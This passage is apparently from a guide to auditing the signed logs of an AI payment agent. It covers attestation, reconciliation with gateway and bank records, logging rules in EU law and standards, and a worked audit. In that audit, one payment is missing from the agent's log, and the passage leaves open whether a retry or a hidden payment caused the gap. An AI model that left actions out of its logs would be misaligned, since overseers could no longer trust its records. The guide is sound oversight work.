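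Clock errors usually leave a pattern. If every payment is timestamped about 3,600 seconds later in the harness's log than in the gateway's, the two logs probably use different time zones. A machine that corrects a fast clock may write record 51 with an earlier time than record 50. If only one payment is an hour off and the others agree to the second, a clock error is an unlikely cause.

### Checking which software signed

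If the firm offers attestation evidence, the auditor checks the hardware's signature, the manufacturer's current revocation list, and the measurements and signing key listed in the attestation report.

The evidence also has to date from the time of the run. A report made today shows what the machine loaded when it last started, which may not be what it was running in May. The auditor can't supply a random number for a run that has already happened, so the firm has to arrange for this evidence in advance. The machine could use a witness's latest signed checkpoint as the random number, then immediately deposit the finished report with the witness. The report must then have been made after the checkpoint was signed and before the report was deposited.

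An unfamiliar measurement in the report may come from a modified kernel or from a recent security update. The auditor should get the update's hash from the software's publisher and compare it with the measurement. A note from the firm's administrator saying that the update was installed is not enough, because the administrator might have modified the kernel.

Some systems check a machine's software before giving an agent its credentials. Kasselman and colleagues call this a *posture assessment*, and their draft requires audit records to include any assessment that influenced a decision. The auditor can look for this entry, but it contains only the result of someone else's check, not the underlying evidence.

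### Reconciling the records

The auditor now checks that every payment in the harness's log appears in the outside records, and vice versa, pairing each payment with only one entry. This is much easier if both records include the same identifier for each payment. Otherwise, she has to match payments by account, amount and time.

Several ordinary differences can look like missing or invented payments:

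- The gateway subtracts a fee, so it lists 4,187 euros where the harness logged 4,200.
- The harness dates a payment just before midnight and the gateway dates it just after.
- The gateway lists a payment and its refund, while the harness logged only the payment.
- An employee made a payment by hand from the same account.

The auditor should check each explanation against evidence. A fee should match the gateway's price list, for example, and a refund should appear on a bank statement.

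### If the outside record is wrong

Zhao's model assumes that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them and that the audited party can't alter those records. The proof about the firm's own log doesn't depend on the independent writers' accuracy. If these writers can make mistakes, more histories fit the same evidence, which makes a claim even harder to support.

The other verdicts depend on complete records. If the accounting service silently loses one approval, the payment looks unapproved, and the auditor wrongly finds that the claim is contradicted. If the gateway instead omits an unapproved payment from its list, she may wrongly find that the claim is supported. In Zhao's email case, the auditor knew that the log for a whole hour was lost. Losing a single entry is more dangerous because the log still looks complete.

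The logs' independence can also be doubtful. In the email case, the firm's own IT and identity teams supply the two logs. That may be good enough if the auditor suspects only the team that runs the agent, but not if she suspects the firm's management, which could give orders to all three teams.

She should therefore test the outside record as well. If the firm's balance at the gateway fell from 50,000 to 41,600 euros with no fees or deposits, 8,400 euros left the account, so a list with only one payment of 4,200 euros must be incomplete. She could also use a third record, such as the supplier's bank statement. If the gateway and the bank each missed one payment in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one payment in a million. The third record adds much less if the bank copies its data from the gateway.

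### Stating the verdict

The auditor's verdict should address the claim set at the start and list the records it relies on. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. The loss should not be treated as a violation, because the missing approval might have existed, but treating it as harmless would reward firms for losing inconvenient records.

She should also avoid conclusions that the records can't support. An approval shows that someone used the manager's account to approve a payment, but not what the manager understood or intended, or who is legally responsible.

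### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The text adopted in 2024 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or tamper evidence, so Article 12 may not require a signed log, and keeping one may not be enough to comply.

A July 2026 amendment postponed the duty, which according to Zhao now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Material written before the amendment gives an earlier date, such as August 2026 in an announcement by the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which publishes a format for signed AI logs. In the announcement, the organization also promises "cryptographic proof of non-generation", meaning proof that an AI system did not produce certain content. By Zhao's argument,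 such a proof would also need an independent recorder that no request could bypass.

Two technical standards will give more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It entered a late stage of ISO's approval process on 28 August 2026 and was a final draft in September.

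The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the ISO one. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) contains the draft's scope and outline, which includes clauses on choosing events, storing logs and protecting them. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that European standards of this kind can create a presumption that a system complies with the Act. A firm that wants this presumption should check the final clause on log protection before choosing a log format.

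The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is more explicit about tampering. It states that "audit records MUST be tamper-evident" but doesn't specify a method. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a version called *AI Identity Management System*, which keeps this requirement, according to Zhao. The new version is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

The draft also lists the minimum contents of an audit record:

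- the agent's identifier, and the user or system it acted for
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier for matching records
- any posture assessment or risk state that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and the reason

Zhao points out that this list doesn't include the arguments that determine an action's effect. A record of call 3 could satisfy the list by showing that the agent had permission to use `send_payment`, without giving the account or amount. An auditor couldn't tell from that record whether the manager had approved this particular payment.

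Another individual draft submitted to the IETF would partly fill this gap. It describes a signed "Permit" that commits to a hash of the authorized request's exact bytes before the software sends it. A second record contains the hash of the request actually sent. If the two hashes differ, the software sent something other than the authorized request. The auditor would still need the original bytes to see whom the firm paid.

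### Auditing the invoice run

The auditor has already defined the claim about 12 May. She has the four signed records, a checkpoint that the firm deposited with her at 10:03, and the firm's public key from their contract. The key was valid all day, and she finds no sign that the private key was stolen. The firm kept the private key in a file on the agent's machine and has no attestation evidence.

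The gateway lists two payments of 4,200 euros, but the harness's log contains only one of them. Both requests used a certificate that the gateway issued for the agent. The firm accepts that nobody else uses this certificate, so the auditor can attribute both payments to the agent.

| Question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Are the records unchanged? | All four hashes match the checkpoint | Supported from 10:03 onwards; undecidable before then |
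| Who signed them? | The signatures verify with the firm's key, but the harness, its tools and any root user could have read the key file | Supported that the signer had the firm's key; undecidable which program or person it was |
| Are they complete? | The gateway's second payment has no matching record | Contradicted |
| Are they true? | The gateway and the supplier's bank both confirm the payment in record 3, but only the firm's own systems recorded calls 1, 2 and 4 | Supported for record 3; undecidable for the others |

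She then checks the firm's claim about approvals. The accounting service has one approval for 4,200 euros to the supplier's account, given at 10:01. Its approvals are numbered without gaps, and the service confirms that it lost no data that day. Under version 2 of the policy, one approval covers one payment, so the other payment had none, which contradicts the firm's claim.

Her report should list the missing log entry as a separate failure. The records don't show whether the harness repeated the request by mistake or someone hid a payment. She could recommend that the harness attach a unique number to each payment and reuse that number for any retry, so that the gateway can reject duplicate requests.
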